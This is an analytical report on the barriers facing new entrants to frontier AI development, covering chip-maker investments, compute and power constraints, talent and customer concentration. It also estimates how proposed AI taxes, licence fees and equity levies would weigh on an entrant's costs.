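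Discovery Loop uses AI to improve AI. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026), the company has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. It has begun sharing early results with a few companies. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the US$1.2 billion round, and more than 200 individuals invested alongside Alphabet and several venture funds. Alphabet's stake lets it keep some of the value of Dean's work after his departure.

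A billion dollars would rent a one-gigawatt data center for only about six weeks, so a lab with that much money has little chance of winning with the incumbents' method. It has to find one that needs less computing. Such a method would make the incumbents' clusters less of an advantage, but the incumbents could copy it, as several labs copied OpenAI's reasoning models within months, and they would have far more chips to run it on.

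### How a chip maker's investment returns to it

Nvidia has invested in all six companies outside China that have tried to enter frontier AI development since 2023: xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Globes expects the money invested in Safe Superintelligence to return to Nvidia through chip purchases.

Nvidia can recover some of the money it invests in a lab even if the lab never buys a chip itself. Suppose Nvidia pays $1 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends it all on renting new computers from a data-centre company. If $600 million of that rent pays for Nvidia hardware that cost $180 million to make, Nvidia earns $420 million before other expenses, which reduces the effective cost of its shares to $580 million. An ordinary investor would have paid the full $1 billion for the same stake, so Nvidia can accept a higher valuation.

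This holds only if the investment leads to sales Nvidia wouldn't otherwise have made. While chips are scarce, another customer would probably have bought them, in which case the investment brings Nvidia no extra profit on hardware. Nvidia must then expect to gain something else.

One likely gain for Nvidia is a wider choice of customers. Google and Amazon buy many of its chips but also design their own, and Google rents its chips to labs. SSI, which has Alphabet as an investor, used Google's chips before its deal with Nvidia. Sutskever now describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin as SSI's "big bet". The deal thus won over a lab that might have shown it could work without Nvidia's chips.

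A lab that sells shares to a chip supplier gets money and a place in the queue for chips, but it loses some of its freedom to change suppliers. Thinking Machines has agreed to work with Nvidia on training and serving systems designed for Nvidia's hardware. The more software a lab writes for one kind of chip, the more it would have to rewrite to use another. SSI also gave up some secrecy when it showed Nvidia its research.

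### Could the funding stop all at once?

Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia's investment comes back to it as revenue. One concern is that this makes demand for chips look stronger than it is. If those sales raise Nvidia's share price, Nvidia has more to invest in further deals. Another concern is that supplier financing can inflate a lab's valuation. If Nvidia supplies half of Thinking Machines' new money, the $40 billion valuation partly reflects what the lab is worth to Nvidia as a customer.

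Nvidia's investments have a precedent in the late 1990s, when Lucent and Nortel lent new telephone companies billions of dollars to buy Lucent and Nortel equipment. When many of those companies failed after 2000, the manufacturers lost both the loans and the orders. Nvidia is mostly buying shares, which is safer for the labs because they don't have to repay anything. Nvidia also has a much larger business than Lucent or Nortel had to absorb any losses. The $5 billion reported for SSI and the $3 billion discussed for Thinking Machines total less than 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, which exceeded $200 billion.

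Both labs might therefore fail if Nvidia changed its plans, though Nvidia could easily survive their failure. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would have less profit to invest, venture funds would become more cautious, and possible buyers would have less need of researchers. The minimum that investors could expect to recover would then fall just when they needed it. Independent backers might not all withdraw together, but all six companies have Nvidia as a backer.

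The damage to a lab would depend on how much it has committed to spend. SSI has no revenue to lose and few people to pay. Even at $5 million each, 50 employees would cost $250 million a year, so $8 billion would pay them for 32 years. A lab that had agreed to rent a gigawatt at $8.5 billion a year would spend the same amount in just over eleven months.

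## Which barriers still keep newcomers out?

A newcomer has to raise money, match the leading models, and then earn enough from customers to keep operating. Since 2023, eleven companies have raised the money and three have come within six months of the frontier, but none is known to earn a profit from its own models. Most of the eleven were counted as entrants because they raised $1 billion, so the sample makes raising money look easier than it is. Still, for well-known founders, starting money is now the lowest barrier. Most funded labs can't match the leaders because they have too little computing capacity, and the rest still depend on investors because they have too few paying customers.

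### Capital

The eleven companies have raised a combined $97 billion or so, based on the latest available totals. Some of this is debt, and xAI and DeepSeek account for two-thirds of the total. Companies worldwide now spend about $102.5 billion a year on developing AI models, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), which cites Menlo Ventures' report on business spending on AI, *2026* (2026). The money the entrants raised in nearly four years would therefore cover about eleven months of that spending.

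Investors are still interested. DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and Discovery Loop all raised more than $1 billion in the second half of 2026. But each had a famous founder, a rich parent company or an existing business, and a capable group with none of those may never get a meeting with investors.

Newcomers also pay more to borrow. Some of xAI's notes carry 12.5% interest, while most of Anthropic's Broadcom-backed debt carries 5.75%. On $10 billion of debt, that difference comes to $675 million a year. The extra interest is a barrier even by Stigler's strict definition, because only the newcomer bears it.

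### Chips, power and building time

In late 2023 developers waited several months to rent AI chips from the big cloud companies. One developer said that renting them was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). High rental prices in late 2026 suggest that chips are still scarce.

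A lab that can't rent has to build or find someone to build for it. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years from the start of construction. Before that, the developer has to find land and get permits and a power connection, and SemiAnalysis warns that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data centre. It adds that newer developers often announce gigawatt sites on ambitious timetables while the projects are at an early stage. A new lab can avoid some of this by hiring an experienced developer, but its competitors can do the same.

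Connecting to the electricity grid is often the slowest part of building a data centre. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how data centres helped use up the local grid's capacity in West London. From 2022, some housing developers there were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, new ones must now provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand. Companies that connected their sites before this rule have an advantage that newcomers can get only by buying one of those sites.

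Builders can bypass the grid by generating their own power, as xAI did in Memphis. Generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. On a $38 billion site, paying double for generation to save time would add about $2.7 billion, which could easily be worthwhile. The same essay suggests that skilled labour may turn out to be a tighter limit than power.

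xAI's method no longer gives a newcomer an edge, however. SemiAnalysis reports that every AI lab and large cloud company now uses on-site power, and expects it to supply about 3 gigawatts of American data-centre computing by the end of 2026. Newcomers have to compete with all of them for turbines.

### How computing contracts favour existing labs

FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested about $24 billion in the two labs by January 2025, and the labs had promised to spend billions of that on computing from their investors. Internal documents that the companies gave the FTC suggest several ways such deals help labs that already have them.

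A lab that partners with a cloud company may get cheaper computing. Some of the partner labs' discounts were significantly larger than certain discounts that cloud companies advertise. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment, enough to buy 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as at the list price. The FTC staff didn't know what other big customers had negotiated privately, so the documents don't show that partner labs paid less than everyone else.

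A large contract can also leave fewer chips for others. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in bursts and couldn't commit to long-term deals. According to a document from the study, which also mentions hoarding, a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips. Cloud companies have reason to prefer a lab with paying customers, which needs chips all year, to a new lab that needs a great many for the few weeks of a training run.

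Partnerships also transfer know-how in the other direction. One company called engineers who work inside the partner's teams "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical knowledge. A cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. That company's name is redacted, but all three cloud companies build their own models, and Amazon has since come within six months of the frontier with Ergo. The deals may therefore have helped large companies enter while making it harder for small ones.

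At the time of the study, Anthropic had promised Amazon and Google at least $7 billion. Its November 2026 commitments total well over a hundred times as much. It also rents chips that xAI bought to compete with it. Lenders will finance chips that Anthropic promises to lease, but a lab without revenue can't credibly make the same promise.

Some evidence suggests that access to computing capacity doesn't always favor incumbents. Nvidia has agreed to deploy a gigawatt of its systems with Thinking Machines Lab, which suggests that a supplier may reserve capacity for a newcomer when it wants another large customer. Spending commitments also restrict incumbents. Anthropic's 2023 contract required it to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, even if it received a better offer.

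The FTC staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal, and they studied only three partnerships, using documents from September 2024 or earlier. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, said it was uncertain how much the report would matter under the Trump administration, which took office three days after the FTC published it.

### Researchers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had reason to make a rival look desperate, but Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI shows that companies pay such sums to hire a few people. Fifteen $100 million bonuses would cost as much as a $1.5 billion training run.

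The skills needed to train frontier models are scarce because people mostly learn them at the large developers. One company in the FTC study wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. Starting a lab is therefore hard for outsiders but fairly easy for people who have worked at one of those developers. Thinking Machines hired its first researchers from its competitors. None of the companies that gave up on building frontier models blamed a lack of good researchers.

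Keeping staff is harder than hiring them, as the early departures from xAI and Thinking Machines show. Another company in the FTC study said that progress at the largest scale depended mainly on money and computing but also strongly on talent, which fits this record.

### Unpublished know-how and data

Know-how is hard to measure because the companies that have it keep it secret. The best recent clue comes from a study of Anthropic's research by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals don't know everything it knows, though a company might also redact more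 than it needs to.

Newcomers can learn a lot by themselves. Thinking Machines, for example, more than doubled its score on the Artificial Analysis index in under four months. Much of the necessary knowledge is also public. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out that DeepSeek described its main savings in public technical reports.

Economists disagree about whether data keeps newcomers out. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, treat data and computing as the two decisive barriers. They call such inputs "quasi-essential", meaning that a rival can operate without them but customers will find its product less attractive. Grogan replies that models learn mostly from public web pages, books and code, which any team can process.

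xAI's history favours Grogan on this point. Owning X gave it a huge private supply of posts, and Grok still lost its lead in under a month. Data from paying customers' work may be more valuable, but a newcomer gets that only after it has customers.

### Customers

Menlo's report estimates that US businesses spend nearly all of their budgets for language model access on three incumbents. The report draws on a September 2026 survey of almost 400 people who make decisions about AI at American companies.

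| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if readers think Anthropic is winning. But Menlo's ranking is consistent with TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*, which separately found that Anthropic earned more from selling tokens in July 2026 than any competitor, despite charging higher prices.

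Businesses use newcomers' models much more than these shares suggest. Open-weight models processed 19% of the survey companies' tokens but accounted for only 4% of their model spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Moonshot's Kimi accounted for 61% of the spending on open models, DeepSeek 15% and Zhipu 11%, so Moonshot's share of all model spending was about 2.4% and the three companies' combined share about 3.5%. The companies earned less than that, since others can host an open model and keep some or all of the payment.

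Rapid market growth lessens this barrier. Business spending on AI use rose from $33 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of $176.8 billion in September 2026. If spending on model access grew at the same rate, the "all others" group more than doubled its revenue while its share fell from 12% to 5%.

Google's decline shows that customers will switch even from a company with a strong model and a huge sales network. Most spending goes to the models businesses consider best for the work, especially programming, so an entrant that lags by even two or three months can lose most of its potential revenue.

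### The case that entry is closing

Vladimir Nesov argues in a forum analysis that the time needed to build large computing sites keeps newcomers out. A newcomer's best hope is a new method that beats the old ones with less computing. But such a method will usually work even better with more computing, which the incumbents have. A one-gigawatt site takes one to two years to build, so even a newcomer with a country's budget would have to wait that long to use its method at full scale. By then the incumbents would have copied the method and run it on their existing sites. Nesov concludes that this shut out almost all potential entrants in 2025 and 2026.

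There is some evidence that competitors can copy ideas quickly and that large computing sites take longer to build. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. An incumbent that copied a newcomer's idea as quickly would have 8 to 20 months to use it before the newcomer's site opened. xAI built its first cluster exceptionally fast, but it took about 20 months after its talks with Oracle ended to reach a gigawatt.

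Nesov expects the sites that serve individual companies to approach 5 gigawatts in the next few years and cost about $200 billion each, an amount few companies in any industry could pay.

The delay could set newcomers back further if METR's finding is right. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

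This could push an entrant out of contention even if it keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose the leader and an entrant six months behind it both improve by 14 index points a year. If the leader then doubles its pace to 28 points a year and the entrant stays at 14, the entrant will be nine months behind after one year and fifteen months behind after two.

METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. At that rate, the entrant in the example would be less than eight months behind after a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include unreleased Anthropic models.

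Moonshot's record is the best test of this case so far, and it is evidence against the case. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's lag behind the leaders fell from nearly seven months in November 2025 to a little over four in July 2026, over the same period that METR found Anthropic speeding up. Moonshot also rents its computing and has never built a gigawatt site. Entrants can use AI in their own research too, including open-weight models that no incumbent can withdraw. But the lag is measured only on released models, so Moonshot may be further behind than it looks if the leaders are keeping better ones for their own researchers.

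Nesov's argument also depends on incumbents recognising a good idea in time. Google published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, was the first to build a hugely popular product on it. Incumbents have been more alert since then.

### The case that entry is still open

Grogan argues that training a large model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage. Open-weight models have caught up for most purposes, the methods are public, and developers now get much of their improvement from post-training and from letting models reason for longer. OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and got a better model. If capability no longer depends on the largest pre-training run, a newcomer doesn't need to pay for one.

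A newcomer can also start from someone else's model. Companies save time, computing and money by building on open models instead of training from scratch, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026). Use of open models grew about 22-fold in a year. Researchers keep leaving the incumbents to start labs, and investors keep funding these labs.

Some of Grogan's evidence is weak. The argument relies heavily on DeepSeek's training cost of under $6 million, which covers only the final training run. GPT-5 shows that post-training can replace some pre-training, but reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a lot of computing.

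Later spending also went against Grogan's March 2026 claim that companies building applications were displacing the model developers. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were taking 69% of business spending on AI, up from 50% a year earlier, even though open models had caught up enough to win a fifth of usage.

Marty and Warin's view of DeepSeek has held up better. They argued in 2025 that efficient methods reduce the need for computing power at the margin but don't remove the advantage of scale. DeepSeek has since fallen further behind the frontier and raised about $23 billion, partly to buy chips.

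Both cases assume that ideas spread quickly. A newcomer can then get close by copying what the leaders have worked out, but the leaders can stop it from getting ahead by copying its ideas and running them on more chips. This would produce a group of capable followers and very few new leaders, which is roughly what has happened since 2023. xAI led for less than a month, and no other entrant has led.

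### Could the threat of entry keep incumbents in check?

Incumbents might behave competitively even if nobody new overtakes them. In the early 1980s the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the theory of contestable markets, which says that a market with one or two sellers can have competitive prices if others could easily enter. If the only airline on a route charged too much, a rival could move a plane there, undercut it for a few months, and fly the plane elsewhere when fares fell. The first airline knows this, so it keeps its fares low.

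For this to work, the newcomer needs the same technology and costs as the incumbent. It must be able to win customers before the incumbent cuts its prices and to leave without large losses, which means little of its spending can be sunk.

The last two conditions work together. If a newcomer would lose S dollars by leaving, and has T months before incumbents respond, entry pays only if it can earn more than

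S ÷ T

a month in the meantime. Incumbents can safely make excess profits up to that level. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on entry and could get $6 billion back from its chips. It would lose $2 billion by leaving, so with four months before incumbents respond, it needs to earn more than $500 million a month. In a slump that left it only $2 billion for the chips, it would need more than $1.5 billion a month.

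Frontier AI partly meets the exit condition. A lab that owns its chips can rent them out at a good price, at least during a shortage, as SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google show. But it can't recover its research spending, and a lab that leases chips from another company on a long contract may have to keep paying for them.

Newcomers' computers can take years to build, while an incumbent can cut its prices in a day or release a better model within weeks, as OpenAI did after Grok 4. If incumbents respond in one month instead of four, the lab in the example needs to earn more than $2 billion in that month. Newcomers also have higher costs, because they pay more to borrow and lack some of the incumbents' know-how.

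Judging by prices, the threat of entry is more effective just behind the frontier than at it. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, any cloud company can download it, offer it to customers on rented chips, and stop when the business is no longer profitable, losing little beyond the effort of setting it up. The average price of open models fell from $0.45 to $0.13 per million tokens in a year, as would be expected if easy entry keeps prices down.

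Closed models cost on average more than five times as much as open ones, and businesses still buy them, which shows that incumbents can charge a large premium for being a few months ahead. Part of that premium covers costs, since Anthropic spent nearly half of its revenue on computing alone in the second quarter of 2026. Marciniak thinks that open models and rented computing make the market more contestable but still dependent on advanced chips and large clouds.

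Entrants limit the premium that developers can charge for the best model, even if they never take the lead. Customers will pay extra only for what the best model can do and a cheap one can't, and each good open model makes that difference smaller. Moonshot receives perhaps 2.4% of what American businesses spend on models, but it probably affects the prices they pay for much of the rest.

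## How large would a tax be beside the costs entrants already bear?

A 10% tax on a $1.5 billion training run would be $150 million. That is 12.5% of the $1.2 billion Discovery Loop raised in its seed round, but only about 0.65% of the roughly $23 billion DeepSeek raised in 2026. The cost of a frontier run usually grows by about that much in a month. The 10% rate is an assumption, because the AI taxes American politicians proposed in 2026 fall mostly on sales, electricity or company shares rather than on the risk a training run creates.

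### What politicians have proposed

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products, automation and wealth, but does not list a tax on training runs. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) compares several of the more detailed plans, which members of Congress put forward in the summer of 2026. The investor Mark Cuban had suggested a tax on tokens in May, as Digital Today reported.

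| Proposal (2026) | Rate | Who would pay | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar's bill (August) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher | large AI companies | public jobs |
| Ron Wyden's white paper (August) | a "low single-digit" percentage of receipts | data-centre operators, except small local ones | help for workers and communities |
| Andrea Salinas's bill (August) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | data centres above 1 megawatt | housing, public land, infrastructure |
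| Mark Warner's bill (July) | no new tax, but slower deductions | owners of AI data centres | revenue and energy efficiency |
| Bernie Sanders's bill (June) | half of the company's shares | companies with over $200 million a year from AI | public ownership |
| Mark Cuban's idea (May) | under 50 cents per million tokens | commercial AI services | revenue |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for regulators. Most of the plans in the table aim to redistribute. Salinas's tax would also give data centres a reason to save electricity. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax that would do the same, apparently the first in the United States tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

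Casar's bill is partly corrective too. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the bill would save jobs by offsetting a tax break for companies that automate work. But the harm it addresses is unemployment, and a lab that trained a dangerous model and sold nothing would pay little or nothing. For open-weight models, the business using the model pays, and only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. An entrant that gives its models away could therefore avoid much of the tax.

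Casar's rates apply while unemployment is at 5% or less, and they increase as unemployment rises. The bill exempts some research and non-profit uses, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Some executives have named similar rates. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Dario Amodei suggested a tax of 3% of the revenue from using models, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said the company was willing to pay 10% on its token usage.

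### What the proposals would cost an entrant

A new lab has few sales, so a tax on sales costs it little at first. Under Casar's 3% tax, a company that earns $1 billion a year from AI would pay $30 million a year.

The same tax can be heavy for a company with sales but thin profits. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, point out that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% or 200% of a company's net income. A company with $100 of sales would owe $4 whether its costs were $90, leaving a $10 profit, or $98, leaving a $2 profit. An entrant that loses money would have to pay the tax with its investors' funds. It would owe nothing under an ordinary tax on profits, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

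Most labs would pay taxes on data centres through their rent. Wyden's white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, 2026), would charge the operator. If the rate were 3% and the operator passed all of it on, a rented $1.5 billion run would cost $45 million more. Salinas's tax would add $15 million, or 1% of the cost of the run, if a one-gigawatt site ran at full power for nine weeks and used about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours. That estimate assumes the government can measure the electricity, but Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel warn in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (2026) that utilities don't monitor power that a data centre generates on site, and on-site generation is now common among AI labs.

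Warner's bill would stop owners of AI data centres from deducting the full cost of their equipment in the first year. They could still deduct it later, so the bill would mostly change the timing of their taxes. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036. A lab with no taxable profit gets no immediate benefit from the early deduction anyway.

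The proposed token taxes differ in size far more than their wording suggests. American businesses pay an average of about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. Cuban's upper limit of 50 cents per million would raise the closed-model price by 71%. It would nearly quintuple the open-model price, but Cuban would exempt open-source models. Barrientos's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token* reports that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California proposed a tax of a fraction of a cent per token. Even a thousandth of a cent per token is $10 per million, 14 times the average price of a closed model. Unless the fraction was much smaller still, the tax would have eliminated most of the sales it was meant to raise money from.

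Developers could also easily reduce a charge per token, because they decide how their models divide text and could use longer tokens to pay less for the same work. Wamhoff and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different token counts on different models. Casar's bill partly avoids this problem by taxing the value of the tokens instead of their number.

### What a corrective tax would charge for

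A tax aimed at the risk from frontier AI would have to fall on development itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In one illustrative calculation with three labs, the "takeoff" period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if they all follow the same limit on research. A new entrant adds to the danger partly by making the other labs race harder.

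Suppose a $1.5 billion training run adds $1 billion of expected harm, of which the lab and its owners would bear $100 million. A corrective tax should then equal the other $900 million, or 60% of the run's cost. Nobody can estimate the expected harm with confidence, because that means multiplying a small, disputed probability by an enormous loss. Gan's two speeds suggest a large gap between private and shared interests, but turning that gap into a tax rate would require putting a dollar value on a catastrophe.

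Critics of taxing computing power mostly judge it as a way to raise money or protect jobs. Brookings' *Future tax policy* warns that it would discourage companies from building data centres, and prefers taxes on the services AI provides to final users. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that governments should help workers adapt instead of slowing AI down. These are good objections to a revenue tax, but they apply to a corrective tax, which is supposed to reduce training, only if the lost training would have done more good than harm.

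There is no proposed rate, so this section uses taxes of 10%, 50% and 100% of training compute cost as illustrations. These are round numbers, and there is no evidence that any of them is the right rate.

### The tax beside an entrant's money

On a $1.5 billion run, the three rates come to $150 million, $750 million and $1.5 billion.

| Lab and money raised | 10% tax | 50% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
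| Discovery Loop, $1.2 billion | 12.5% | 62.5% | 125% |
| Mistral, about $7.5 billion | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, about $23 billion in 2026 | 0.65% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| xAI, about $42 billion before its sale | 0.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

The first row is hypothetical because Discovery Loop couldn't pay for a $1.5 billion run even without a tax. It would have to train something smaller, and a percentage tax would shrink with the run. Thinking Machines' Inkling took about $15 million of rented computing to train. A 10% tax on that would have been $1.5 million, less than a thousandth of the company's $2 billion seed round. DeepSeek's row is also hypothetical, because the company trains in China and would pay only if China adopted the tax.

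Comparing a tax with money raised also understates its burden, because a lab that fails can sell or rent out its chips but can't get the tax back. In the earlier example of a lab that spends $8 billion on entry and could recover $6 billion, a $150 million tax is under 2% of the outlay but 7.5% of the $2 billion it could lose.

What the tax covers matters as much as its rate. If a lab spends a share s of its research computing budget on final runs, a tax at rate t on those runs alone equals a tax of

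t × s

on the whole budget. At the three labs with published estimates, s ranges from about 10% to 23%.

| Share spent on final runs | 10% tax | 50% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (OpenAI) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 12% (Zhipu) | 1.2% | 6% | 12% |
| 23% (MiniMax) | 2.3% | 11.5% | 23% |

If a lab devotes the same share of its research computing spending to final training runs as OpenAI does, a $1.5 billion final run implies $15 billion of research computing in total. A 10% tax would cost that lab $150 million if it applied only to the final run, and $1.5 billion if it applied to all research computing. Zhipu spent $216 million on research computing in the year to June 2025. The tax on final runs would have cost it about $2.6 million, and the tax on all research computing $21.6 million, or nearly 4% of what it later raised in its stock-market listing.

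The narrow tax is also easier to avoid. A lab could make its final run shorter and do more of the work in earlier runs, or train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Taxing all research computing would remove most of the incentive to do this, but it would also tax small experiments that create little risk.

### The tax as months of cost growth

Training costs rise so quickly that a tax can be compared with a delay. If the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of g each year, then after τ years it is g^τ times as high. A tax at rate t makes it 1 + t times as high at once. The two are equal when g^τ = 1 + t, which gives

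τ = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g) years.

The two estimates of g are 3.5, from Epoch AI's recent data, and 2.4, from Cottier and colleagues' older sample.

| Tax on the run | Months of growth at g = 3.5 | Months of growth at g = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 9.5 |

If the final run takes the same share of the research computing budget as at OpenAI, a 10% tax on that run alone adds 1% to the budget. If the budget also grows 3.5-fold a year, it grows by 1% in about three days. The same tax would equal a longer period of growth if training costs rose more slowly.

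Entrants have absorbed years of rising costs, but they also had more to gain because the market they expected to sell to was growing. Business spending on AI use, for example, grew more than fivefold between 2025 and September 2026. A tax would raise their costs without bringing them new customers, so their record does not show that they could absorb a 100% tax.

Suppose a lab expects a $1.5 billion run to bring in $2 billion, for a profit of $500 million. After 6.6 months of growth at the faster rate, the run costs $3 billion. If expected revenue grows at the same rate, it reaches $4 billion and the profit doubles to $1 billion. A 100% tax today also raises the cost to $3 billion, but expected revenue stays at $2 billion, so the lab would lose $1 billion. The lab might recover part of the tax by raising prices, particularly if its rivals paid it too, but it would need 50% more revenue to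 break even. The formula measures the size of a tax and does not predict how entrants will respond.

### A licence fee or a tax on new chips

A fixed fee is much harder on small labs than a percentage tax. The table shows a fee of $150 million per model, again as an illustration.

| Model | Cost of final run | Fee as a share of cost | Months of growth at g = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical frontier run in 2026 | $1.5 billion | 10% | 0.9 |
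| Thinking Machines' Inkling | $15 million | 1,000% | 23 |
| DeepSeek's V3 | $5.6 million | about 2,700% | 32 |

The fee would be 0.8% of the cost of an $18 billion frontier training run in 2030. For companies that train cheap models behind the frontier, it would still be many times the cost of training.

A government could exempt small training runs, but the cut-off might exempt a larger model while charging a smaller one. U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, counts a model as an AI service if training it took at least 10^25 operations, and lets the Treasury adjust that figure each year. If a licence fee used the same threshold, Inkling would be just above it, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro might be exempt, since its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24, though post-training could push it over the threshold.

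Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, distinguishes taxes on the stock of chips and data centres from taxes on the flow of computing. A tax on new purchases alone would favour companies that already own chips, and those companies have a large advantage even without the tax. Matsuoka measures the cost of running models in dollars per petabyte of data that chips read from memory. In 2026, a newcomer with new chips pays about $0.174 per petabyte, 3.2 times the roughly $0.054 that an incumbent pays on H100s it has already paid off.

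On Matsuoka's assumptions, buying the hardware accounts for about 86% of the newcomer's cost. A 10% tax on new hardware would raise that cost by about 1.5 cents per petabyte, to about $0.189, and widen the gap to 3.5 times. If the government instead charged 1.5 cents on every petabyte, whether the chips were old or new, the gap would narrow to about 2.7 times. These figures are for serving customers, not for training, and a newcomer that can rent older chips may not face the whole gap.

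Wyden's plan would lower the tax for operators with older equipment, except the largest companies. If a fifth of a data centre's assets, by original cost, dated from before 2024, the operator's tax would fall by a fifth. A newcomer building its first site in 2026 would get no such reduction.

### A tax on past training

A tax on finished training runs would fall mostly on incumbents. A lab that had never trained a large model would owe nothing, and its next run would cost no more than before. The tax could raise money, but it couldn't reduce risks that labs had already taken. It would discourage new runs only if investors expected the government to tax those later too.

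Sanders's bill is the nearest real proposal, because it taxes companies that have already succeeded. A company with over $200 million a year in AI receipts would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of it. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* explains that new companies would also owe the tax once they reached that size. Mistral's revenue is already above the threshold. If the bill applied to it, the company would give up shares worth over €10 billion at its September valuation, more than the €6.5 billion it has raised in total.

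The bill would also make later fundraising more expensive. After the first payment, the company would have to give the fund one share for every new share it issued to anyone else. To raise $1 billion from investors, it would have to issue $2 billion worth of shares, which is equivalent to a 100% tax on new equity. The charge would not apply to borrowed money, but newcomers pay the most to borrow.

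A lab with no sales would owe nothing under the bill for years, but its investors would have to allow for the tax from the start. In the earlier example, an investor buys into a lab valued at $32 billion and gets back about 16 times the investment if the lab becomes worth $1 trillion. Giving half the company to the fund would cut that return to about eight times the investment. If the investor gets nothing back when the lab fails, the chance of success needed to break even rises from 6.4% to 12.8%.

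## Would a tax stop the next entrant?

A 10% tax on training would probably not stop a lab with famous founders, because investors already value such labs at many times the money they need. It could stop a less well-known group that was barely worth backing, though nobody knows how many such groups there are. It could also stop a lab that seemed able to bear the tax, if the higher cost gave incumbents a new way to keep rivals out. Studies outside AI have linked fairly small increases in taxes or entry costs to falls in entry ranging from a sixth to three-quarters.

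### The entry condition

In the simplest case, a company enters if

p × V > K × (1 + t),

where p is its chance of success, V is what success would be worth to its owners, K is the cost of trying and t is the tax rate. Suppose trying costs $10 billion and success is worth $200 billion. Without a tax, a lab breaks even with a 5% chance of success, because 5% of $200 billion is $10 billion. A 10% tax raises the cost to $11 billion and the break-even chance to 5.5%.

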